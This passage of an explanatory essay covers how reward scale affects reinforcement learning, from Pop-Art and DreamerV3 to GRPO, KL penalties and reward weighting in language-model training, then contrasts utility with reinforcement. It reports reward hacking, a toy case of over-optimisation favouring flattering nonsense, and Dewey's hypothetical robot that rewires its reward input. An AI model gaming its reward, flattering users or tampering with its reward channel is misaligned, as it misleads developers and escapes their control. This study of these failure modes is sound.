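as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. (This α is not the learning rate.) The average of −ln π(a) is the policy's entropy, so α rises when the entropy is below the target and falls when it is above. If the rewards double, the program becomes less random, its entropy drops below the target, and the temperature rises until it has roughly doubled too.

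*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Control Parameters for AUV Stabilization under Current Disturbance* (2023) applies soft actor-critic to underwater vehicles and states that the reward scale no longer needs tuning when the temperature is learned. By November 2026, *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) included the learned temperature in its description of the "vanilla" algorithm.

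This fixes the balance between reward and entropy, but the critic can still be sensitive to reward scale. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) tested a related algorithm on HalfCheetah with different reward scales. A version that limited the critic's updates with a fixed boundary learned poorly when rewards were a tenth or a hundredth of their usual size. Performance was similar across scales when the boundary and the gradient size depended on the variance of the returns.

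### Several goals in one network

Reward scale matters more when one network learns several tasks. Games with large scores produce large errors, which dominate the network's updates. Similarly, one of Humphrys's programs can gain control of a shared body when its rewards grow. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games, normalising the values separately for each game. The table shows the agent's median score as a percentage of human performance.

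| | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | About 60% | Close to 0% |
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Pop-Art doesn't suit every training method. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) found that it made a different Atari agent significantly worse. That agent saw highly rewarding situations from the start of training, possibly before Pop-Art had estimated the mean and standard deviation well enough to prevent damaging updates.

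The agent did better with a function that compresses large values, roughly √(x + 1) − 1 for positive x. This turns 99 into 9 and 9,999 into 99. Doubling a large value raises the compressed value by only about 41%, so scale still matters, but less. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes compression as the dominant way to handle unclipped rewards in Atari games.

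Schaul and colleagues tried a simpler method, which they called return-based scaling. It divides each prediction error by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

R is the reward, G is the return and γ is the discount factor, which varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. If all rewards double, the errors and σ both double, so the errors divided by σ stay the same.

Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference across the 57 games for an agent with one set of value estimates, probably mainly because Adam was already compensating for scale. When Schaul and colleagues replaced Adam with a simpler optimiser, the agent played at about chance level at every learning rate they tried.

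They then gave the network ten outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or original rewards. Without scaling, the ten-output agent did hardly better than the single-output one, because the outputs with the largest errors dominated training. Return-based scaling greatly improved its performance. Adam couldn't do the same, because it doesn't distinguish between the outputs that contribute to a parameter's gradient. These comparisons used only one training run per game, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any single game.

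Reward clipping gave the best overall scores among the single-output agents, even though it makes games such as Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve. Initial estimates also affect learning in Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step. A network's estimates normally start near zero, and an agent needed about 500 million frames of play to get its average estimate right. Starting the estimates at a suitable negative value removed this delay, and the agent passed human performance in under 2 billion frames.

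The score counter in another game, Asterix, resets when it reaches one million, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art adapted quickly to these rare events, and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling remained stable because it uses statistics from all of training. A method that adapts quickly can follow real changes in the rewards, but a single extreme reward can also destabilise it.

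### One configuration for many tasks

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, combines several of these ideas. It learns a model of its environment and uses the model's predictions to improve its policy. With a single configuration, it outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples.

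DreamerV3 predicts rewards and values on a roughly logarithmic scale, so a few huge numbers can't dominate training. When it updates its policy, it divides the returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, which largely ignores extreme results like the one in Asterix. This scaling allows the entropy bonus to have the same weight in every task.

DreamerV3 divides estimated returns by their range only if the range is greater than 1. When rewards are rare, most of the variation in the estimated returns may be noise, and dividing by a tiny range would magnify it. The algorithm is therefore only partly scale-invariant. If the range grows from 10 to 20, the normalised returns stay the same, but if it grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the returns count twice as much relative to the entropy bonus.

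Hafner and colleagues also removed these techniques one at a time. The objective for training the model of the environment made the largest difference on average, followed by the normalisation of returns and the method of predicting rewards and values. Handling reward scale was important, but it was only part of the reason one configuration worked on so many tasks.

### Evidence and advice from 2025 and 2026

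Sensitivity to reward scale is still easy to produce. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, scaled the rewards in Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. The experiment compared A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm; A2C with Pop-Art; and Disco103, an update rule found by a computer search for rules that learn well. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means perfect play.

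| Rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with Pop-Art | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Pop-Art kept A2C from failing when rewards were large, but not when they were small. A fixed entropy bonus or a lower limit on the estimated standard deviation could explain this, though Luo tested neither. Disco103 has an internal memory that carries over from one update to the next. When Luo reset this memory after every update, the score at the smallest scale fell from 0.83 to almost zero, while the score at the largest scale hardly changed.

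The results also depended on the task. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, Disco103 performed well even with rewards a hundredth of their normal size, and A2C kept 77% of its usual performance. In a simplified version of Freeway, rewards a tenth of their normal size cut Disco103's performance to about 15% of its usual level.

Shifting rewards by a constant can also cause problems in learning. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) trained agents to protect a simulated network of ten computers. An agent received 1 for each step on which no computer was compromised and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a constant from both rewards strongly affected learning with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, even though it shouldn't change the best policy here.

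The cause was a limit on the gradients that the policy and the critic shared. With a discount factor of 0.92, subtracting 1.5 from every reward lowers the value of the worst situation from 0 to −18.75. A critic that starts near zero then makes large errors, which use up most of the limit, so the policy changes little. The researchers gave the policy and the critic separate networks with separate limits, and tuned some other settings. On the simpler version of the task, in cases where the researchers knew the best policy, almost every agent then found it, whichever constant they had subtracted. On the harder version, the largest shift still led to worse results in some conditions.

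Normalising the returns is another common remedy. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns returns of 3, 5 and 7 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Doubling the original returns or adding 10 to each gives the same three numbers after normalisation, so a simple policy-gradient program learns exactly the same way. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves this for rewards scaled by a positive number or shifted by a constant, provided the program normalises the returns separately for each stage of training.

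Normalisation also turns returns of 4.9, 5 and 5.1 into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A trivial difference can therefore cause as large an update as an important one, much as Bavard and colleagues' participants overvalued the better of two 10-cent symbols. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends normalising advantages to help training in practice, but warns that this changes the exact direction of the gradient and that the mean and standard deviation are unreliable in small batches. *K-Score* (2026) adds that running estimates can be inaccurate when returns change during learning. It proposes using a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements.

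Engineers can also make learning easier by multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which doesn't change the best behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) rewards a program with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for declining to answer, and penalises wrong answers so that it should answer only if its chance of being right is above a chosen target. For a target of 99%, the penalty is 99, which can cause very large updates. Multiplying all three rewards by 0.01 gives 0.01, 0 and −0.99. The program should still answer in the same cases, but the update from a single mistake no longer outweighs everything else it is learning.

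## Reward scale in the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to make its answers more useful. The model writes an answer, another program scores it, and a policy-gradient update makes highly scored answers more likely. Unlike an Atari game, a conversation has no built-in score, so the developers must decide how to score answers.

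### Scores from human comparisons

One source is a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. Reviewers see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is softmax choice between two options at a temperature of 1. If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that reviewers will prefer A 73% of the time. It gives the same probability for scores of 103 and 102 as for scores of 3 and 2, so the zero point is arbitrary. Reviewers only compare answers to the same question, so the zero point can also differ between questions, and a poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily as good as a recipe that scores 3.

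The difference between two answers' scores measures how consistently reviewers prefer one to the other, so it can be large even when the preferred answer is only slightly better. If every reviewer notices a spelling mistake and prefers the answer without it, the formula fits best with a very large gap, even if nobody minds the mistake much.

Reward models also estimate these gaps imperfectly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which ranks the answers and ignores the sizes of their scores. The rationale is that a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in quality between some answers but not between others.

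For tasks with a definite right answer, a simple program can check the result and return 1 or 0. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used automatic checks of accuracy and format to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the company as saying it chose these checks because a neural reward model may suffer from "reward hacking" in large-scale training. In reward hacking, the language model finds ways to score highly without doing what its developers wanted.

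### Doubling the reward against a fixed penalty

When developers train a language model with a reward model, they usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the language model's earlier behaviour, called the reference policy. The best policy is then the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of response A against response B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

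Doubling the scores doubles the exponent, so the reward pulls the model away from the reference twice as strongly, just as halving β would. The arbitrary zero point has no effect here, because only the difference between the scores matters.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty is included because a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are ordinary, 9% are good and 1% are flattering nonsense. Their true values are 0, 1 and −1, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the best policies are as follows.

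| Scores multiplied by | Good answers | Flattering nonsense | Average score (original units) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 32% | 26% | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 14% | 84% | 1.81 | −0.70 |

As the pull towards high scores strengthens, the average score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then falls. A moderate pull mostly helps the good answers, since they were more common to begin with, but a strong pull favours whichever answer has the highest score, however rare it was.

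Researchers call this *over-optimisation*. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with the early finding that the gap between the learned reward and the true reward grows predictably as optimisation gets stronger. It reports similar declines in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

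Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the amount of comparison data affects the results of reward optimisation. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for true preferences, and trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its judgements of pairs of answers. Beyond a certain KL divergence from the reference model, stronger optimisation can stop helping or make the answers worse. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, whether they reweighted the policy or picked the highest-scoring of several answers. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a large one, which may have errors of its own.

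Doubling the scores without also doubling β therefore brings the model closer to the point where over-optimisation begins.

Developers often weaken or drop the penalty when an automatic check supplies the reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that such a check doesn't become less accurate as the model's answers change, which removes the main reason for the penalty. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. With no penalty and only one reward, doubling the reward mainly changes the size of the updates, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels that change.

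### How GRPO removes the scale

DeepSeek's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), removes the scale before the update. It doesn't train a critic to predict the reward. Instead, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The table works this out for four answers, of which only the first is correct.

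| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages (correct, wrong) | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73, −0.58 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 11, 10, 10, 10 | 10.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58 | 0.75, −0.25 |

As with other normalised returns, doubling the rewards or adding a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. (Some programs define the standard deviation slightly differently and get 1.5 and −0.5 in every row.)

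This normalisation also changes how reward scale interacts with the KL penalty. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) shows that, with large groups, each round of GRPO reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the advantage divided by β, so doubling the raw rewards no longer increases their influence relative to the penalty. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) derive a different formula for the policy GRPO settles on, because they find that its penalty doesn't behave quite like the usual KL divergence. But the rewards still enter only through the advantages. In groups of two, the better answer always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are. If the program subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reward scale matters again.

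### The objection to dividing

Liu, Chen and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation changes which questions the model learns most from. If nearly all the answers in a group are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small, so the division gives that question extra weight. They call this a *difficulty bias*.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to each question. If four are right and four are wrong, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles the advantages. If seven are right and one is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples them. The lone wrong answer then gets an advantage of −2.65, but the seven right answers get only 0.38 each, and the evenly divided group still produces the larger update if right and wrong answers differ to the same degree in both groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, therefore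 exaggerates the effect when it concludes that the formula "shouts loudest" about questions that are almost decided.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this for rewards of 1 and 0. With the division, a group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average gradients of its right and wrong answers. Without the division, the update equals the square of the standard deviation times the same difference. The 7–1 group's update is therefore 66% as large as the 4–4 group's with the division, and 44% without it.

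The division also changes the goal of training. If the model answers a question correctly a fraction p of the time, a small improvement in p is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)) when groups are large. This weight is 2 for a question the model gets right half the time and 4.6 for one it gets right 5% or 95% of the time. Without the division, every question has the same weight, and the goal is the average success rate.

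Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using 215,608 mathematics problems that another model had attempted 64 times each. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would contribute 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These figures also assume large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it, because such small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers and then add nothing to the update.

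Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It also corrects a second bias, which arises because GRPO averages the update over the length of each answer. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per word than a short one, which may teach the model to give longer answers when it is wrong.

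A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on competition mathematics with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO kept the model's reasoning performance while making its wrong answers much shorter. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. Dr. GRPO corrects for length and also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The experiment made both changes together, so its results support the first more than the second.

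### Later evidence on the division

In the largest comparison, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with automatic checks. They tried dividing the rewards by the standard deviation within each question's group of answers, dividing by the standard deviation across the whole batch of questions, and not dividing at all. All three versions performed similarly, and they chose the batch version, which was marginally better. Dividing the whole batch by one number cancels the effect of doubling every reward, and it doesn't favour some questions in the batch over others.

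The division may help with hard questions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, which represented each of 6,000 questions by a single adjustable number, the hardest quarter of questions reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. But dividing by a number that is never above 0.5 at least doubles every update, so larger steps may explain part of the gain. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also defends the division, on the grounds that it adapts the step size to each question.

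A developer who wants to emphasise hard questions has no obvious reason to emphasise very easy ones equally. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a rule from Tajwar and colleagues that divides by the group's mean reward instead. With large groups, a question with success rate p gets a weight of 1/p, which is 20 at a 5% success rate and only 1.05 at 95%. Doubling the rewards still has no effect, but adding a constant to them now does.

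The case against dividing by the standard deviation is stronger when the rewards come from a reward model, because dividing by a small standard deviation can enlarge differences that arose by chance. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards on open-ended tasks after replacing the division with a fixed multiplier of 6. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved the quality and variety of answers when a noisy reward model scored them, but had little effect when the rewards were exact and mostly zero.

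Practice has moved towards leaving out the division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek's own V3.2 report calculates advantages by subtracting only the mean. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, turns the division off because it amplifies noise when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Its rewards lie on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so the designers control their size directly.

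### When several rewards compete

Many developers reward more than correctness. DeepSeek-V3.2's training for reasoning tasks also penalised length and rewarded keeping to one language. If a program adds such rewards together, their relative sizes matter, as they did for Humphrys's programs competing to control one body.

Suppose an answer gets between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 0 or 1 for formatting. A correct but badly formatted answer gets 3, while a wrong but well-formatted one gets −2. If good formatting earns 10 points instead, the wrong answer gets 7 and outscores the correct one. GRPO can't correct this because it normalises only the total reward, which removes the effect of doubling both rewards but not of doubling one.

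Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that normalising the total also loses information. Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, which can be 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. The advantages are the same if the second answer earns both rewards.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The better answer now gets +1 for earning one reward and +2 for earning both. A final normalisation across the batch keeps the updates from growing as developers add more rewards. Multiplying the formatting reward by ten has no effect, so developers who want to prioritise one reward have to weight it after normalisation.

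Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this by training a model to call external software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
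| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation lowered accuracy only slightly, but the model never learned the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward had a wider range than the format reward. When the answers in a group differ only in format, their rewards have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the difference. Without the division, these groups produce much smaller updates than groups that differ in correctness. With a model twice as large, GDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank to 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

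### Why a smaller weight may not help

A second experiment combined a reward for correct mathematics with a reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Under both methods, a small model earned nearly all of the length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under the other method.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tried to protect correctness in a 7-billion-parameter model by giving the length reward less weight. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it. Length is much easier to improve than correctness, so the model still learned to keep answers short when the length reward counted for less.

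GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also cancel the length reward's weight entirely. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the length reward varies. Halving its weight then halves both the differences between the answers' rewards and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. This cancellation can't explain why the weight also made little difference under GDPO, which applies weights after normalising each reward.

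Giving the length reward only to correct answers was more effective. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

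With GDPO, this raised accuracy above its starting level, although more answers ran over the limit than under the ordinary length reward. When rewards conflict, the outcome therefore depends on their relative scale, how easily the model can earn each one, and whether it can earn one without the other.

*Aryabhata 2* (2026) multiplies the rewards for accuracy and format. Doubling either reward doubles the product, so their relative scale does not matter. If each reward is 0 or 1, a well-formatted wrong answer earns nothing.

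Normalising each reward separately can still enlarge trivial differences. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines 0-or-1 checks with reward-model scores and puts them on a common scale, using statistics computed from the answers the model gave before training. These statistics stay fixed, so the scale doesn't shift as the model changes.

The right balance between rewards may also change during training. When *SAW* (2026) applied GRPO with equal weights to a tool-use task, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing. The paper proposes weights that vary with the stage of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) extends GDPO in a similar way, shifting weight from rewards the model already earns reliably to those it still often misses.

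## Should utility and reinforcement be distinguished?

The contrast between planners and animals suggests a quick argument that utility and reinforcement are different. Doubling a planner's utility function changes none of its choices, but doubling a reinforcer, such as a pigeon's grain, does change behaviour. The scale of reinforcement therefore has a behavioural meaning that the scale of utility lacks.

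Utility and reinforcement should be distinguished in one important sense, but the argument from scale doesn't establish this. Doubling every utility doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that maximises exactly. But softmax agents and language models trained with a KL penalty do behave differently when their rewards double, because the temperature or the penalty stays the same size.

The claim about reinforcers is less well supported. Catania's pigeons pecked a single disc no faster for six seconds of grain than for three, and McSweeney's birds divided their pecks between discs in much the same way when given twelve times as much food. Larger rewards do tend to raise the breakpoint, which is the most responses an animal will make for one reward before it gives up, and a larger reward on one disc draws pecks away from the other. GRPO, an algorithm for training AI models, cancels out a doubling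 of all the rewards before it computes the update.

Even where both claims are true, "doubling" means something different in each.

| Agent | One reward doubled | Every reward doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | Choices can change | Choices stay the same |
| Pigeon | More pecks go to the larger reward | Untested, since effort, rest and preening would have to count double too |
| Simple policy-gradient program | Updates and the best policy can change | Updates double and the best policy stays the same |
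| Program that normalises its returns | Updates and the best policy can change | Updates and the best policy stay the same |

The argument compares a planner whose rewards all double with a pigeon that gets more of one reward. Doubling only one of the planner's rewards can change its behaviour too. For example, an exact maximiser can press a lever twice as fast when only its reward for food doubles.

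A fairer comparison would double every reward for both a planner and a learning program. For a simple program, this acts like doubling the learning rate, so the program may behave differently halfway through training, while the planner's behaviour stays the same. An engineer can remove this difference by normalising the returns, and the program still learns by reinforcement. Sensitivity to reward scale is therefore a common side effect of reinforcement rather than its defining feature.

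### A ranking and an event

A utility function ranks outcomes, including ones that never happen. Reinforcement is an event that changes a learner, so it has to happen to have any effect. If touching a hot stove has a utility of −10, a robot that can predict the damage will avoid the stove from the start. A robot that learns only by reinforcement has no reason to avoid the stove until it has touched it.

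Utility and reinforcement also differ when a reward arrives exactly as expected. If a monkey gets the juice it predicted, the prediction error is zero, so it learns nothing new. But the monkey still prefers juice to no juice, so a utility function that describes its choices must assign juice a higher utility.

Potential shaping makes use of the same gap, because it can give a program useful feedback much sooner without changing which policy is best.

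A single number can serve as both utility and reinforcement, as the reward for winning a game does. These uses would remain distinct even if doubling the number affected both in the same way.

Researchers can also describe an agent's utilities without knowing anything about the rewards that trained it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether language models' free-form answers matched the utilities the researchers had assigned to each model. In one question, the model had to say which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. These utilities summarise the models' preferences, and they would fit equally well if we doubled them all.

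Confusing the two uses can distort attempts to learn what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Researchers usually treat the result as the person's utility function. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that this conflates reward with value and leaves out why a person values something. A program that watches someone visit the dentist every six months might conclude that they find dental examinations rewarding, when they only want healthy teeth. It could then wrongly predict that they would keep going even if a pill made the visits unnecessary.

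### How hard to punish a dog

Dog training is a harder case, because the trainer's signal has to both convey value and reinforce behaviour. Suppose a dog chews up a £5 slipper one day and a £500 shoe the next. One view is that the owner should use whatever punishment teaches the dog best, and that anything beyond that is just anger, however expensive the shoe was. The opposing view is that punishment should normally scale with the value of the object, because the owner wants the dog to know that some objects matter far more than others, and punishments that didn't reflect this would mislead it.

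The policy-gradient update shows why someone might not want to set punishments in proportion to price. Suppose a program in the dog's place is equally likely to chew an object or leave it, and has a learning rate of 0.1. A penalty of 1 for chewing the slipper lowers its chance of chewing the slipper again to 47.5%, which is too small a change to be much use after one attempt. A proportionate penalty of 100 for the shoe lowers its chance of chewing the shoe to about one in 22,000. If the program can't yet tell a shoe from a rubber toy, it may never chew its toys again either.

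But a dog can learn the wrong trade-off if the penalty doesn't depend on the value of what it chews. Suppose the hall always contains a slipper, while the bedroom contains a shoe one day in ten and is otherwise empty. The dog picks a room and chews whatever it finds. On average, the owner loses £5 if the dog picks the hall and £50 if it picks the bedroom. The table shows which room a dog would pick if it had learned the penalties and tried to keep them low.

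| Penalties for slipper and shoe | Expected penalty in the hall | Expected penalty in the bedroom | Dog's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.1 | Bedroom |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.2 | Bedroom |
| 1 and 100 | 1 | 10 | Hall |
| 0.01 and 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Hall |

Punishing the shoe twice as much as the slipper ranks them correctly, but the dog still chooses the wrong room. The penalty for the shoe must be more than ten times the penalty for the slipper to change that. Multiplying both penalties by the same number doesn't affect this choice, so the trainer can pick whatever scale suits the dog's learning. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, because the ratios should depend on value while the scale should depend on what works for teaching.

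That compromise doesn't always work. With penalties of 0.01 and 1, the shoe penalty is mild enough, but the slipper penalty is now a hundred times weaker than before. A dog's owner has only one signal to send, whereas an engineer can separate utility from reinforcement with a method such as Pop-Art, which keeps the true ratios between rewards. But a signal that matches value doesn't always produce the best learning. In Time Pilot, the program trained with clipped rewards did better than the one trained with true rewards.

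The same disagreement extends to pain. On one view, pleasure and pain are a natural approximation to a utility scale. People feel many kinds of each, but they have to combine them to make a decision, and the result works like a single number.

The opposing view is that pain is too strange to be a utility. Someone whose hand is trapped under a boulder may know that they will die unless they cut it off, and still be unable to do it. If pain were just a negative number in a sum, cutting off the hand would be as easy as giving up $10 to get $10 million. People would also presumably choose ten hours of intense but harmless pain over a painless lobotomy. A planner assigns utilities to outcomes it predicts, whereas a person feels pain in the present and can faint from it.

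Defenders of the utility view reply that pain is supposed to distract, because an animal that could ignore it would leave fewer descendants. Keeping present pain separate from the expectation of future pain also helps the animal work out which action caused the damage. These are good explanations of why pain is useful, but they describe it as a teaching signal and an alarm rather than as utility. The lobotomy example also shows that people weigh other things against pain. Pain can therefore affect the utilities that describe a person's choices without being those utilities, whatever we can infer from its strength about how the person feels.

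### Which goals rewards can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If rewards can express every goal in this way, utility might seem unnecessary as a separate idea.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions under which a reward function can represent an agent's preferences. If preferences over histories meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, a reward function always exists in a weak sense. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened.

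For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must meet a fifth condition. Take any two histories and add the same step t to the beginning of both. The condition says that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the added step. An earlier event can leave the gap between two futures alone or shrink it, but it can't widen or reverse it.

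Ordinary preferences can break this rule. Suppose someone values tea at 2 and water at 1, but after a biscuit values tea at 5 and water still at 1. The biscuit widens the gap between tea and water from 1 to 4. A reward based only on the latest drink cannot capture this unless the drinker's current observation records the biscuit.

When all five conditions hold, the reward function is unique except for a positive scale factor. This is stricter than the result for utility functions, which also allows adding a constant. It fits Knox's grid, where adding 2 to every reward made the longer route better.

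Bowling and colleagues also distinguish an agent's own goals from its designer's. Their theorem covers both, but in the designer's case it proves only that rewards can express what the designer wants, not that an agent trained on those rewards will end up wanting the same thing.

*Utility versus Reward function* (Armstrong, 2018) compares the two. A utility function scores a whole world, and a reward function scores each history as it unfolds. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, either can replace the other without changing the best policy.

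We can turn a reward function into a utility function by adding up the rewards. To turn a utility function into a reward function, we choose any default policy and reward the agent for each change in its expected utility under that policy. Suppose delivering a parcel has a utility of 10 and failing has a utility of 0. The expected utility under the default policy is 4 at the start and 7 after a good first step. If the delivery then succeeds, the rewards are 3 and 3, which add up to 6. If it fails, they are 3 and −7, which add up to −4. Both totals are 4 less than the utility of the outcome, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

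The conversion can fail when the agent may run forever. In an example adapted from Armstrong, an agent gets a utility of 1 if it always presses the left lever and 0 if it ever presses the right one. If the default policy eventually presses the right lever, the expected utility is 0 at every step, so all the rewards are 0 and give the agent no reason to keep pressing left.

A default of always pressing left would avoid this problem, because the first press on the right would then bring a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the penalty would have to be about 11% larger for each step before that press to keep the same weight in the return. It would eventually exceed any fixed limit on the size of rewards, even though the utilities stay between 0 and 1.

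The equivalence also requires an agent that calculates every probability perfectly. A program that learns by trial and error may respond very differently to two reward functions with the same best policy. In the parcel example, rewards of 3 and 3 give the program feedback after the first step, while a single reward of 10 on delivery gives it none until the end.

### Who controls the reward

Reward and utility can differ even for an agent that maximises perfectly. In 2011 Daniel Dewey contrasted agents that maximise the rewards they will receive with agents that use a fixed utility function to score the futures they predict. The difference appears when an agent can tamper with its own motivation.

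Suppose a robot can either finish a bridge, which earns a reward of 10 from its designers, or rewire its reward input to deliver 100. If it maximises reward, it rewires the input. A second robot has a utility function that assigns 10 to a finished bridge and 0 to anything else. It could rewrite this function so that every future scores 100, but it judges that plan by its present function. The plan produces no bridge, so it scores 0, and the robot builds the bridge.

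Doubling every number changes neither agent's decision, because the reward maximiser then compares 20 with 200 and the utility maximiser compares 20 with 0. Both agents are indifferent to scale but make opposite choices, so the argument from scale does not account for one of the most important differences between reward and utility.

Critics objected that reward maximisers and utility maximisers behave alike. A powerful reward maximiser could learn to produce almost any finite sequence of actions if its designers controlled its rewards and early experiences. The designers could also set its final reward equal to the utility of the outcome, and it would then appear to choose exactly like a utility maximiser. Dewey replied that rewards come from the environment, so a designer can't make them equal utility by definition. If the agent could interfere with how the designer delivers rewards, they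 would no longer reliably match the utility of the outcome.

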